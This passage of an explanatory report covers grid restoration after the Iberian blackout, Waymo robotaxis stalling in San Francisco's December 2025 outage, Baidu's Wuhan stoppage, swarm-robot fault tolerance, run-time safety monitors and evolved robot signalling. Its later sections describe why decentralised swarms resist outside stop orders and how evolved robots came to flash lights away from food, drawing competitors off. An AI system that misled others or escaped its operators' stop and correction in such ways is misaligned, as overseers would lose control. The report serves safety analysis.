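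Portugal's grid was back in full service after 12 hours and Spain's after 16. Engineers restored the grids partly with power from France and Morocco and partly by black start, in which a power station restarts without outside power and then energises the lines around it. Several black-start attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia. Some distributors and generators lost their voice communications, and solar plants that nobody could control remotely made the small restored areas unstable.

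The panel recommended that generators respond to voltage wherever possible, that operators automate shunt reactors, and that Spain keep to the 380–420 kV range. It also called for checks on relay settings, emergency plans that cover fast voltage changes, and realistic black-start tests every three years. These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether they are followed. Fresco maintains that the grid is now more robust.

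Restoring power after a blackout remains a weak point. In October 2026 the CNMC, Spain's competition regulator, criticised Red Eléctrica over coordination and called on it to take more control of the power stations responsible for restoring supply (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The regulator also warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process.

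## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Across the affected area, driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped in the road. Their software could request confirmation from staff that a junction was safe to cross, and that evening the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. The cars got stuck waiting for people to respond, whereas the protective relays in the North American and Iberian blackouts had acted without human confirmation.

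### From the fire to the suspension of service

According to the utility, PG&E, the main outage began at 13:09 and peaked about two hours later, when some 130,000 customers were without power (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic signals went dark across the area. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars operated there at some point between noon and 23:00.

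According to Waymo, its cars had no notable trouble with unlit traffic lights for the first few hours. The company began recalling some cars at about 15:00 because its own buildings had lost power. At about 17:00, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions until they got an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55 and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

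The city's records show trouble earlier in the day. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, reports that the first fire crew to reach the substation, at 14:20, found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to spend time moving it to make room for the crews behind them. The car may have stopped for a reason other than a dark traffic signal, but from about 15:00 the city's emergency dispatchers were also calling Waymo for help.

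Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. The city received most of its reports between 18:00 and 20:00, and Mission Local (2025) described groups of two to five Waymos stalled at corners in the rain. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that PG&E had restored power to 110,000 customers by Sunday morning. Waymo's cars returned that afternoon, except in areas still without power.

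### Seven thousand crossings and a delayed ambulance

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days after the blackout, states that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. According to the filing to the CPUC, the fleet also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. That is an average of nearly two stops for each of the 829 cars, but several accounts misreported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

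Not all of these stops happened at dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold a car for two minutes. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesman told KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars. The 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes each, which adds up to at least 53 hours. The exact total is unknown because Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city how long the cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority.

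The 7,000 crossings and the blocked streets are compatible. If a car gets through each dark junction without a long stop 98% of the time, and crosses ten of them, its chance of at least one long stop is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18.$$

With 800 cars, that would leave about 145 stuck at some point in the evening. These rates are invented, but they show why a high success rate per junction is a poor predictor of whether an ambulance can get down the street.

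SFMTA identified 42 incidents with a known location, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. An ambulance dispatched at 17:14 encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. At about 17:40, another robotaxi fully blocked Grant Avenue in the path of a fire crew heading to a burning building.

These records probably miss many cases, because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. They are also not enough to fully separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the outage, which alone raised emergency calls to the city by about 40%. The number of cars that first responders moved is also in dispute. Waymo knew of two, while the city had records of at least four.

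The delayed ambulance comes closest to a loss of control, though SFMTA does not say whether the patient came to harm.

### How the requests outran the staff

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes it also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe and appropriate, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

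On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times and for different reasons, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo had about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about 43 for each assistant. During the blackout, hundreds of cars needed help for the same reason within a few hours.

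Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how fast its staff answered them, so the following figures are invented. Suppose the staff can clear 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. If $\lambda$ is the number arriving each minute, $\mu$ the number cleared and $t$ the minutes since the surge began, the number waiting $Q$ and the wait $W$ for a new request are

$$Q = (\lambda - \mu)\,t, \qquad W = \frac{Q}{\mu}.$$

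After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new request will wait 15 minutes. The table continues the example from that point, when arrivals fall to 30 a minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 90 | 0 | none |

The surge lasts half an hour, but the backlog takes another hour to clear, even though staff are by then handling requests faster than new ones arrive. This is one reason to act as soon as requests start to climb. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the climb began.

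A manager who looks only at response times on normal days also gets little warning of how close the fleet is to its limit of 40 requests a minute. At 20 requests a minute the staff are idle half the time, and at 35 they are busy but still keep up, apart from short queues when several requests arrive together. Above 40, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

A real queue would level off sooner than the invented one, because a car waiting at one junction cannot drive to the next and send another request. With 829 cars in the area at various times, a queue of 600 would include almost three-quarters of them, and it would stop growing because most of the fleet was standing still.

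Waymo's phone lines were overloaded too. SFMTA records 31 calls from city dispatchers to the company's hotline for first responders, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually contacted the company himself. Michele Riva, a passenger whose car stopped a minute from his destination, told Mijares Torres that he gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked home.

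Elon Musk said the blackout had not affected Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers, so each car had someone on board to decide what to do at a traffic light that had lost power.

### Cars that blocked other cars

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. He suggested that this gridlock may be hard to clear when the driving software and the remote staff treat each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

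Suppose a remote assistant clears car A to cross a junction, but A cannot move because car B has stopped at the next junction and the road between them is full. If B asked for help after A did, staff who answer requests in the order they arrive will reach B later, and A will stay stuck until B moves. To clear the street, staff would need to know which car was blocking the others and release it first.

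Smith also suspected that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many arrive, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He called these explanations speculation, and Waymo has not published enough to test them. But the company later told city supervisors that it had set up a triage system for operational problems, which suggests that its previous arrangements were inadequate.

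This was a common-mode failure, in which cars with the same software met the same dark traffic signals. The fleet did not organise itself. The cars did make things worse for one another by needing help from the same staff and blocking the same lanes, but human drivers stuck behind a broken-down lorry also block one another.

Riva thought stopping was the right response for his car, and for a single car it may have been. Smith objects that a stop in a live traffic lane is not a safe resting state if a human driver would not have stopped there. Under the usual industry classification, a level 4 car can reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in the lane until someone answers arguably belongs in level 3.

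### Waymo's changes and the regulators' response

Waymo now marks regions that have lost power, so that cars there have more information about the outage and send fewer requests for help. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the invented queue, cutting arrivals from 60 a minute to 40 would prevent a lasting backlog just as well as increasing staff by half. Marking the regions is therefore sensible, but it addresses only one cause of requests.

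The company told supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. At the hearing, it would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. It said it had not stopped the service sooner because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

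Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure entirely foreseeable. Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge", but the evidence supports Koopman. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that accounted for remote assistants being overwhelmed. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

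San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis because that power lies mainly with the state. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to disclose how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, the company voluntarily released the number of stops, while arguing that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

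SFMTA asked the state to require every operator to write an emergency plan, consult local agencies about it, test it with them in exercises and update it as the fleet grows. It also wanted cities to receive data on the number, duration and location of stops. Tying these duties to fleet size makes sense because twice as many cars facing the same blackout could send about twice as many requests. Koopman wanted regulators to go further and demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

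California had passed a relevant law, AB 1777, in 2024, but it gave operators until 1 July 2026 to staff a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The law also lets first responders direct driverless cars to stay out of an emergency area.

### Wuhan and later stoppages

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 20:57, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* quoted a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars were affected. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police recorded no injuries, although Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes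 system fragility at scale* (2026) mentioned videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

Police suspected a system failure. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central servers, after which the cars stopped where they were, as programmed. This is unconfirmed, and Baidu had still not published a specific cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

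If the commentary is right, a single fault in a shared system was enough to cause the Wuhan incident, without a blackout or a surge of requests. Smith had raised a similar possibility for San Francisco, where a failure of the mobile network would have cut the cars off from all remote help.

The Chinese authorities responded more forcefully than the American ones. They suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide a few weeks later (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Authorisations had resumed by July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). Apollo Go returned to some outlying parts of Wuhan in August, after four months.

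A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle the situation with its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Such a rule could also help in a blackout like San Francisco's if a very late answer counted as a failure of remote help.

Since the blackout, Waymo's cars have blocked streets in San Francisco for other reasons. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, about a dozen sat in gridlock among crowds and closed roads, some until their batteries ran flat, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). On 18 November, several stopped at flooded junctions during heavy rain. Waymo paused its service in the city around 11:00 that day, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo's update for power cuts would not have helped cars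 stopped by flooding.

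## Laboratory robot swarms and their partial failures

Researchers in Bristol have studied how self-organising swarms fail, using small laboratory robots that stay together and move towards a target without a leader. They found that a swarm copes well with a robot that has stopped working completely, but that a robot whose motors have failed while its other systems still work can hold back the whole group.

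### A rule that keeps robots together

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) analysed a swarm whose robots have short-range radios and no information about their own positions. They suggest that a swarm of marine robots could, for example, find and surround an oil spill. Each robot in the swarm regularly broadcasts an "I am here" message containing its own identity and those of its immediate neighbours. The other robots do not pass this message on.

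Suppose robot A loses contact with robot B. A counts how many of its remaining neighbours still list B as a neighbour. If that number, $n$, is no greater than a threshold $\beta$, A turns round:

$$n \le \beta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{A turns through } 180^\circ.$$

The threshold is normally 2 or 3. With $\beta = 2$, A drives on if three of its neighbours still list B, and turns back if only two do. When A's number of connections rises again, it sets off in a new random direction. The robots drift as a loose cluster, although none of them can measure where the cluster is.

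The target carries a beacon to attract the swarm. A robot that detects the beacon raises its threshold to infinity, so it turns back whenever it loses contact with any neighbour. Robots that cannot detect the beacon keep the low threshold. The resulting difference in how the robots move carries the whole swarm towards the beacon until they surround it.

Winfield and Nembrini tested the rule extensively in simulation and less so on physical robots. They describe the physical tests as an "embodied" simulation to check that the rule still works with noisy sensors and motors, not as a real application.

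### Why a half-broken robot does more harm than a dead one

Winfield and Nembrini used failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list every fault they can think of in a component and work out what each would do to the whole system. They considered faults in one robot or a small number, which they conservatively took to mean less than 5% of the swarm.

| What fails in the robot | Effect on the swarm |
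|---|---|
| Motors | The robot anchors the swarm, slowing it or stopping it from moving |
| Radio | The robot wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle |
| Avoidance sensors | The robot may hit obstacles or the target |
| Beacon sensor | At worst, the swarm moves slightly more slowly |
| Control system | Hard to predict; the robot may get lost or anchor the swarm |
| Everything | The robot becomes a stationary obstacle |

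A robot whose motors have failed but whose radio still works stays in place and keeps broadcasting "I am here", a message that does not indicate whether it can move. As the swarm moves off, the robots nearest to it begin to lose contact. A robot that loses contact turns back if too few of its neighbours are still in touch with the failed robot, and robots that detect the beacon turn back however many neighbours are in touch. The rule that stops healthy robots from straying therefore keeps them close to one that cannot follow.

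A robot that has lost all power sends no messages, so the others avoid it like any other obstacle. Total power failure is therefore the least serious failure for the swarm, even though it is the worst for the robot. A robot that can't move but still sends messages can anchor the swarm, although in some of Winfield and Nembrini's simulations the moving swarm pulled hard enough to break away.

In a related paper, *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini combined the six faults with five tasks the swarm has to do, such as staying together and avoiding obstacles. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six anchored the swarm in place. They concluded that the swarm was remarkably tolerant of complete failures but less tolerant of partial ones. The count is a poor guide to how often the swarm would fail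 in use, because all six serious combinations affect movement, which the swarm needs to reach its target, and motors are probably the least reliable part of such a robot.

Both papers also say that a swarm has no common-mode failure point because it has no central controller. This is true of its structure, but the robots are identical and run the same program, so they would all share a design error, as a fleet of robotaxis would. Winfield and Nembrini treat design errors separately and say these errors are much harder to analyse for a whole swarm than for one robot. Their table of faults covers only breakdowns in a few robots.

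### Whether a larger swarm is more reliable

People often assume that a larger swarm is safer because it has more spare robots. But it also has more robots that can break. Suppose each robot has a 1% chance of developing a partial fault during a task, independently of the others. The chance that none of $N$ robots does so is

$$0.99^N,$$

which is 90% for 10 robots and 37% for 100. If one such robot is enough to anchor the swarm, a swarm of 100 will fail on most of its tasks.

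Winfield and colleagues used the same reasoning in a simple model that also included complete failures. If each robot had a 0.1% chance of motor failure and a 10% chance of complete failure, the most reliable swarm had only three or four members. That is too few for the group behaviour to appear, so any swarm large enough to work would be larger than the most reliable size.

The answer changes if the swarm can tolerate some faulty robots, because a larger swarm is then much more reliable. If a swarm can carry on with up to a tenth of its robots disabled, and the chance of a fault is still 1% per robot, a swarm of 10 will exceed this limit about once in 230 tasks, and a swarm of 100 less than once in a hundred million. Researchers have to disable robots in experiments to find out which case is closer to the truth.

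*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) describes a swarm of ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, that moved together towards a beacon. The swarm used infrared light instead of radio. Each robot avoided close neighbours, and turned towards the estimated centre of the swarm after 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything. Robots lit by the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow. This difference moved the whole swarm towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. A single robot could not tell which direction the beacon was in, and the behaviour needed at least five robots.

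The researchers disabled one or two robots and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind, which they called the self-repair time. They ran each case ten times.

| Fault | Mean self-repair time |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
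| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs that succeeded |

One robot with failed motors delayed the swarm far more than two robots that had failed completely. With two robots whose motors had failed, the swarm broke down in four of the ten runs. In the other six, up to three working robots stayed behind with the broken ones. Ten runs is a small number and the times varied widely, but the difference between 879 seconds with one motor failure and 387 seconds with two complete failures is unlikely to be chance.

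Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated what would happen in larger swarms. A larger swarm is wider, so it has further to go before its last member has passed the broken robot. It also moves more slowly. In their model the width grows with $\sqrt{N}$ and the speed falls with $\sqrt{N}$, so the self-repair time $t_s$ grows in direct proportion to the number of robots:

$$t_s = 87.9\,N \text{ seconds}.$$

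The longer the swarm takes to escape from one broken robot, the more time the others have to break. If a robot runs for an average time $T$ between failures, its chance of failing during one self-repair is

$$p = 1 - e^{-t_s/T}.$$

The researchers set $T$ at eight hours, a figure from another team's records of 13 robots over two years. They assumed that a swarm could tolerate failures in up to a tenth of its robots, because a swarm of ten had always survived one partial fault but not always two. For a swarm of 40, they calculated a reliability of 0.5. The other rows in the table below use the same formula.

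| Robots | Self-repair time | Average number failing in that time | Number the swarm can tolerate | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 26 | 10 | under 0.1% |

In swarms of more than about 35 robots, on average more than a tenth of the robots fail during one self-repair, and adding robots makes a breakdown more likely. Adding robots helped in the earlier example because the chance of a fault stayed at 1% regardless of swarm size.

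The figure of 40 robots should not be taken as a general limit. The trials used no more than ten robots, and the model treats every failure as the worst kind, although some would be harmless complete failures. Better robots would also move the limit. If they ran ten times as long between failures, the average share of failures would reach a tenth at about 345 robots instead of 35. A swarm that didn't have to move as one body might not have the problem at all. The work does refute the assumption that any swarm becomes more reliable as it grows.

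Later researchers accepted this and looked for ways to deal with the faulty robots. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, argued that a swarm must actively deal with partial failures because extra robots cannot solve the problem. O'Keeffe (2019), in *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms*, added that the swarm should also identify the kind of fault. Many faults develop gradually, and *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with them before they disrupt the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as waiting for a failure. All these methods depend on telling faulty robots from healthy ones, and a swarm that excluded robots too readily would lose healthy ones.

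### Stopping or correcting a swarm from outside

A swarm has no central controller, so an order to stop has to reach every robot. In the swarm that Winfield and Nembrini studied, each "I am here" message reaches only the robots within radio range. A stop order sent the same way would go no further unless the designers had added a way to relay it. A robot with a broken radio would not receive the order, and it is also the robot most likely to have wandered off.

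The operator also has to notice that something is wrong. No robot has a view of the whole group, and many are too simple to detect when they have finished a job. Winfield and Nembrini give the example of robots that gather objects into a pile and, if nobody stops them, may scatter it and build it again somewhere else. Someone watching from above could see this at once, but data from any one robot might look normal.

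If a stop order reaches only some of the robots, the result depends on what it switches off. A robot that stops its motors but leaves its radio on affects its neighbours in the same way as one with a motor fault, so it would tend to hold them back. This might help to slow the group, but not reliably, since most of the e-pucks escaped from two such robots in six runs out of ten. If the order switched the same robots off completely, the rest would drive round them and carry on.

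Correcting the swarm is no easier, because the rule contains no instruction to wait for a broken robot, so there is nothing for an engineer to delete. Lowering $\beta$ would make robots less likely to turn back for one that had stopped, but also less likely to turn back when they were straying themselves.

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) lists ten questions that engineers should answer before they deploy a swarm, including whether users can intervene to prevent unwanted behaviour. Hunt and Hauert apply the list to an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that monitor pollution in a harbour. An operator on the harbourside stops the swarm by broadcasting a message that spreads through the group, and the robots gather in one area for collection.

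Hunt and Hauert say this would be easy, but it relies on the misbehaving robots to pass on the order. It also brings them all together, which is a hazard on the checklist itself because a dense crowd of robots could damage boats. A more convincing feature of the design is that a robot with a broken motor or sensor switches itself off, which turns a partial failure into a complete one. This should prevent anchoring, as long as the robot can detect its own fault.

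### The AERoS process and the robot cloakroom

Existing safety standards for robots mostly cover single machines. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage process for showing that a whole swarm is safe. The stages are defining what the safety case must cover, setting safety requirements, managing data, designing the group behaviour, verifying it and deploying the swarm. At each stage, the engineers record the evidence for their safety claims.

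They tried the process on a swarm that would run a public cloakroom, storing and fetching jackets at events with between 50 and 10,000 people. The hazards include collisions and robots blocking a path that people need. The requirements apply to the group as well as to individual robots:

- Over a day without faults, the swarm must have no collision at more than 0.5 metres a second.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time.
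- If half the robots lose half their wheels, the number of stationary robots may rise by less than 10%.
- Within three metres of a member of the public, a robot must travel at less than 0.25 metres a second.
- Fewer than five robots may ask a trained worker for help at the same time.

The requirement about wheels addresses partial failure directly, which is an improvement on assuming that robots either work or do not. The limit on requests for help addresses the problem that Waymo's staff faced in San Francisco, but it does not reduce the number of robots in difficulty, so the swarm still needs a safe way for robots to wait once the limit is reached.

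So far, the evidence for the AERoS process in the cloakroom comes from simulation. One expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked all but one of them in a simulated copy of a four-by-four-metre laboratory. The unchecked requirement was that people carry devices which give the robots their location, and it matters because the swarm is meant to slow down near people. A small simulated room is also very different from a crowded event. A follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), uses a scenario lasting a few minutes in which robots fetch items and take them to a delivery zone.

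The example requirements for the cloakroom do not cover hacking or an operator's ability to stop the whole swarm. They set separate limits for broken wheels and broken communications, but none for both faults at once.

### A safety monitor on every drone

Another approach is to leave the swarm software unpredictable but limit what it can make each robot do. A run-time monitor is a simple, separately checked program that overrides a complex one when a safety limit is near. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues designed one for drones that search for missing people (*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, 2026). The monitor runs on its own hardware, so a crash in the swarm software should not disable it.

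The monitor classifies each drone's navigation, propulsion and communications as nominal, degraded or failed. If a motor runs slower than commanded, the monitor limits the drone's flying speed. If satellite positioning becomes unreliable, the drone lands, and if the drone loses contact with the swarm, it returns to base. The drone also broadcasts its condition, so the others can take over its search area while it relays messages. The robots in the Bristol swarms had no such information about a broken neighbour.

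The design aims for less than one uncontrolled crash in ten million flight hours, or $10^{-7}$ an hour. Giacomossi and colleagues assume that the flight computer fails dangerously about once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own hardware does so once in a hundred million. If $C$ is the share of flight computer faults that the monitor catches, the design has to satisfy

$$10^{-4}(1 - C) + 10^{-8} < 10^{-7},$$

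which gives $C > 0.9991$. The monitor may miss no more than nine faults in 10,000.

Giacomossi and colleagues support the concept with calculations but have not built or flown the monitor. They say that engineers would have to inject faults deliberately to test whether it can catch 99.91% of them. They also assume that the monitor and the swarm computer fail independently. A shared power supply could disable both, but they leave such common causes to future work.

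The target crash rate applies to each drone, so the risk adds up across a swarm. If 100 drones each met it exactly, one would crash on average every 100,000 hours of swarm flight. The target for a collision between several drones is stricter, at $10^{-9}$ an hour. The paper sets out which safeguards would have to fail together for such a collision to happen, but it does not show that the design meets this target. The monitor also checks each drone separately, so it could miss harm caused by the group, such as crowding the airspace a rescue helicopter needs, while every drone stayed within its own limits.

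### Eight drones and 140 forced collisions

Few researchers test swarms outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on controlling or checking swarms and found that only 8% included an outdoor experiment. Only 1% involved more than three drones. The paper's own test used eight real drones flying in wind, with ordinary satellite positioning and cheap radios.

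Every half-second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for error in its measurements. It broadcasts the box to the others and compares theirs with its own, without using a central computer. If two boxes overlap, the drones might collide, so they brake and hover.

To test the system, the researchers deliberately sent a wrong order from the ground for all the drones to fly to the same point at the same height. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, and avoided every one. This is the strongest evidence of the three, because it comes from hardware and the researchers created the danger on purpose. It still falls far short of showing the reliability that aviation requires, since a system that missed 1% of collisions would have about a one-in-four chance of passing 140 tests in a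 row.

The system worked even though each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. If each message has a 40% chance of getting lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is

$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99.$$

The drones can send five messages in about two seconds, which usually leaves time to brake. But this calculation assumes that messages are lost independently, and two seconds of radio interference could block all five. Phillips and colleagues calculated that the onboard computers could handle a swarm of almost 4,000 drones, but they expect the radio network to overload at a much smaller size.

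The method protects drones only from others that broadcast their positions, so it would not detect a bird, a building or a drone whose radio had failed. A robot with a failed radio was a minor nuisance in the Bristol swarm, but here it is dangerous because it can fly into other drones, whose calculations do not include it.

The test also did not cover a failure of the radio link to the ground. Each drone had a second, long-range radio for contact with the operator, so orders did not have to be relayed through the swarm. After braking, the drones hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear. If that link had failed, they would have been safe from colliding with one another but still in the air, with their batteries running down.

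## Robots that evolved or learned group behaviour nobody specified

In the Bristol swarms, researchers wrote the rule that each robot followed. Other researchers decide only how to score behaviour and let a program search for whatever scores highest, or they describe a task in words and let a language model produce the controls. Either way, they have to watch the robots to see what behaviour results. In the best-studied case, from Lausanne, Switzerland, simulated robots evolved light signals that helped their group under some scoring rules and harmed it under another.

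### Food, poison and a blue light

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated groups of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide. Two objects in the arena glowed red, one representing food and the other poison. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath each one, which was grey for food and black for poison. Each robot had a ring of blue lights that the others could see.

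A robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds on the food disc and lost one for every 50 milliseconds on the poison disc. Each group had ten one-minute trials. Only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away. Emitting light didn't directly lower a robot's score, but if the light attracted others to the food, the robot risked losing its place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Its ten inputs recorded recent contact with food or poison and the amount of red and blue light in each of four directions. Its three outputs set the speeds of the two tracks and switched the blue light on or off. The rule for the light was

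$$\text{light on if } \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i x_i > 0,$$

where $x_i$ are the inputs and $w_i$ are fixed weights. The network had 30 weights in all, stored as 240 bits, which served as the robot's genes.

The weights started at random, so the first robots could not find food or use their lights sensibly. After each generation, the program selected a fifth of the 1,000 robots as parents, sometimes combined two parents' genes, and flipped each bit with a probability of 1%, or about 2.4 bits per robot. It then sorted the new robots into 100 colonies of ten. It repeated this for 500 generations, and the scoring did not include the blue light.

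### How the choice of parents changed the signals

The program selected either the 200 best individual robots or all the robots in the 20 best colonies, and formed each new colony from either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times, and repeated the runs with the blue lights disabled for comparison.

| Robots in a colony | Parents selected | Where the robots used their lights | Colony score compared with no lights |
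|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Identical | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food | Lower |

When the program selected the best colonies of identical robots, the signal and the response evolved together. Robots approached blue light in all 12 runs where it marked food, and avoided it in seven of the eight where it marked poison. Colonies that marked food scored about a third higher, but no colony of this kind switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A mutation that moved the light from the poison to the food would have driven the other robots away from the food until a second mutation reversed their response. An evolved group can therefore get stuck with an inferior behaviour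 that small changes will not improve.

Unrelated robots selected individually tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs other robots still tended to approach the light. These colonies did worse than colonies with no working lights. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this behaviour evolved in stages. At first the robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, blue light was brightest there. Robots that headed for blue light found food sooner and left more offspring. Once robots had evolved to approach blue light, one that flashed elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food.

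Two findings support this explanation. Attraction to blue light also evolved in a separate experiment where robots could only flash at random. In the main experiment, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if following the light no longer benefited the robots.

The robots and the arena were the same in all four cases, so the difference came from how the program chose and grouped the parents. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* states the general principle that a group performs better the more closely each member's interest matches the group's welfare. Selecting whole colonies is not always enough. When the lights were disabled, unrelated robots selected by colony had the lowest scores of the four combinations, presumably because a poor robot in a good colony became a parent along with the rest.

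All the figures come from simulation. The researchers then loaded an evolved set of genes onto real tracked robots and reported that the robots behaved as the simulated ones had. This suggests that the behaviour did not depend on a quirk of the simulator, but it does not show how often each strategy would evolve on hardware.

### How the light near the food went out

A later study, also in simulation, looked more closely at unrelated robots selected individually. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, measured how much the blue light revealed about the location of the food. They divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded the share of time $p_q$ that the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$. The information in the light was

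$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 4}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q.$$

$I$ is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if it is always in the brightest quarter.

The information peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. It would have that value if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%. Robots that lit up near the food attracted competitors, so selection favoured robots that lit up there less. The information fell steeply until generation 46, and after generation 52 the robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison.

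The robots never stopped shining their lights near food entirely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never did it, but 11.2% did it more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that when the light reveals less about where food is, fewer robots follow it, so a robot loses less by shining near food. Selection against the behaviour therefore weakens as it becomes rarer, while mutations keep bringing it back.

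This variety makes testing harder. If an engineer took ten robots at random from this population, the chance of missing the 11.2% minority altogether would be

$$(1 - 0.112)^{10} \approx 0.30.$$

The tests would have to cover many more robots than would be needed if all of them ran the same program.

### Deception without intent

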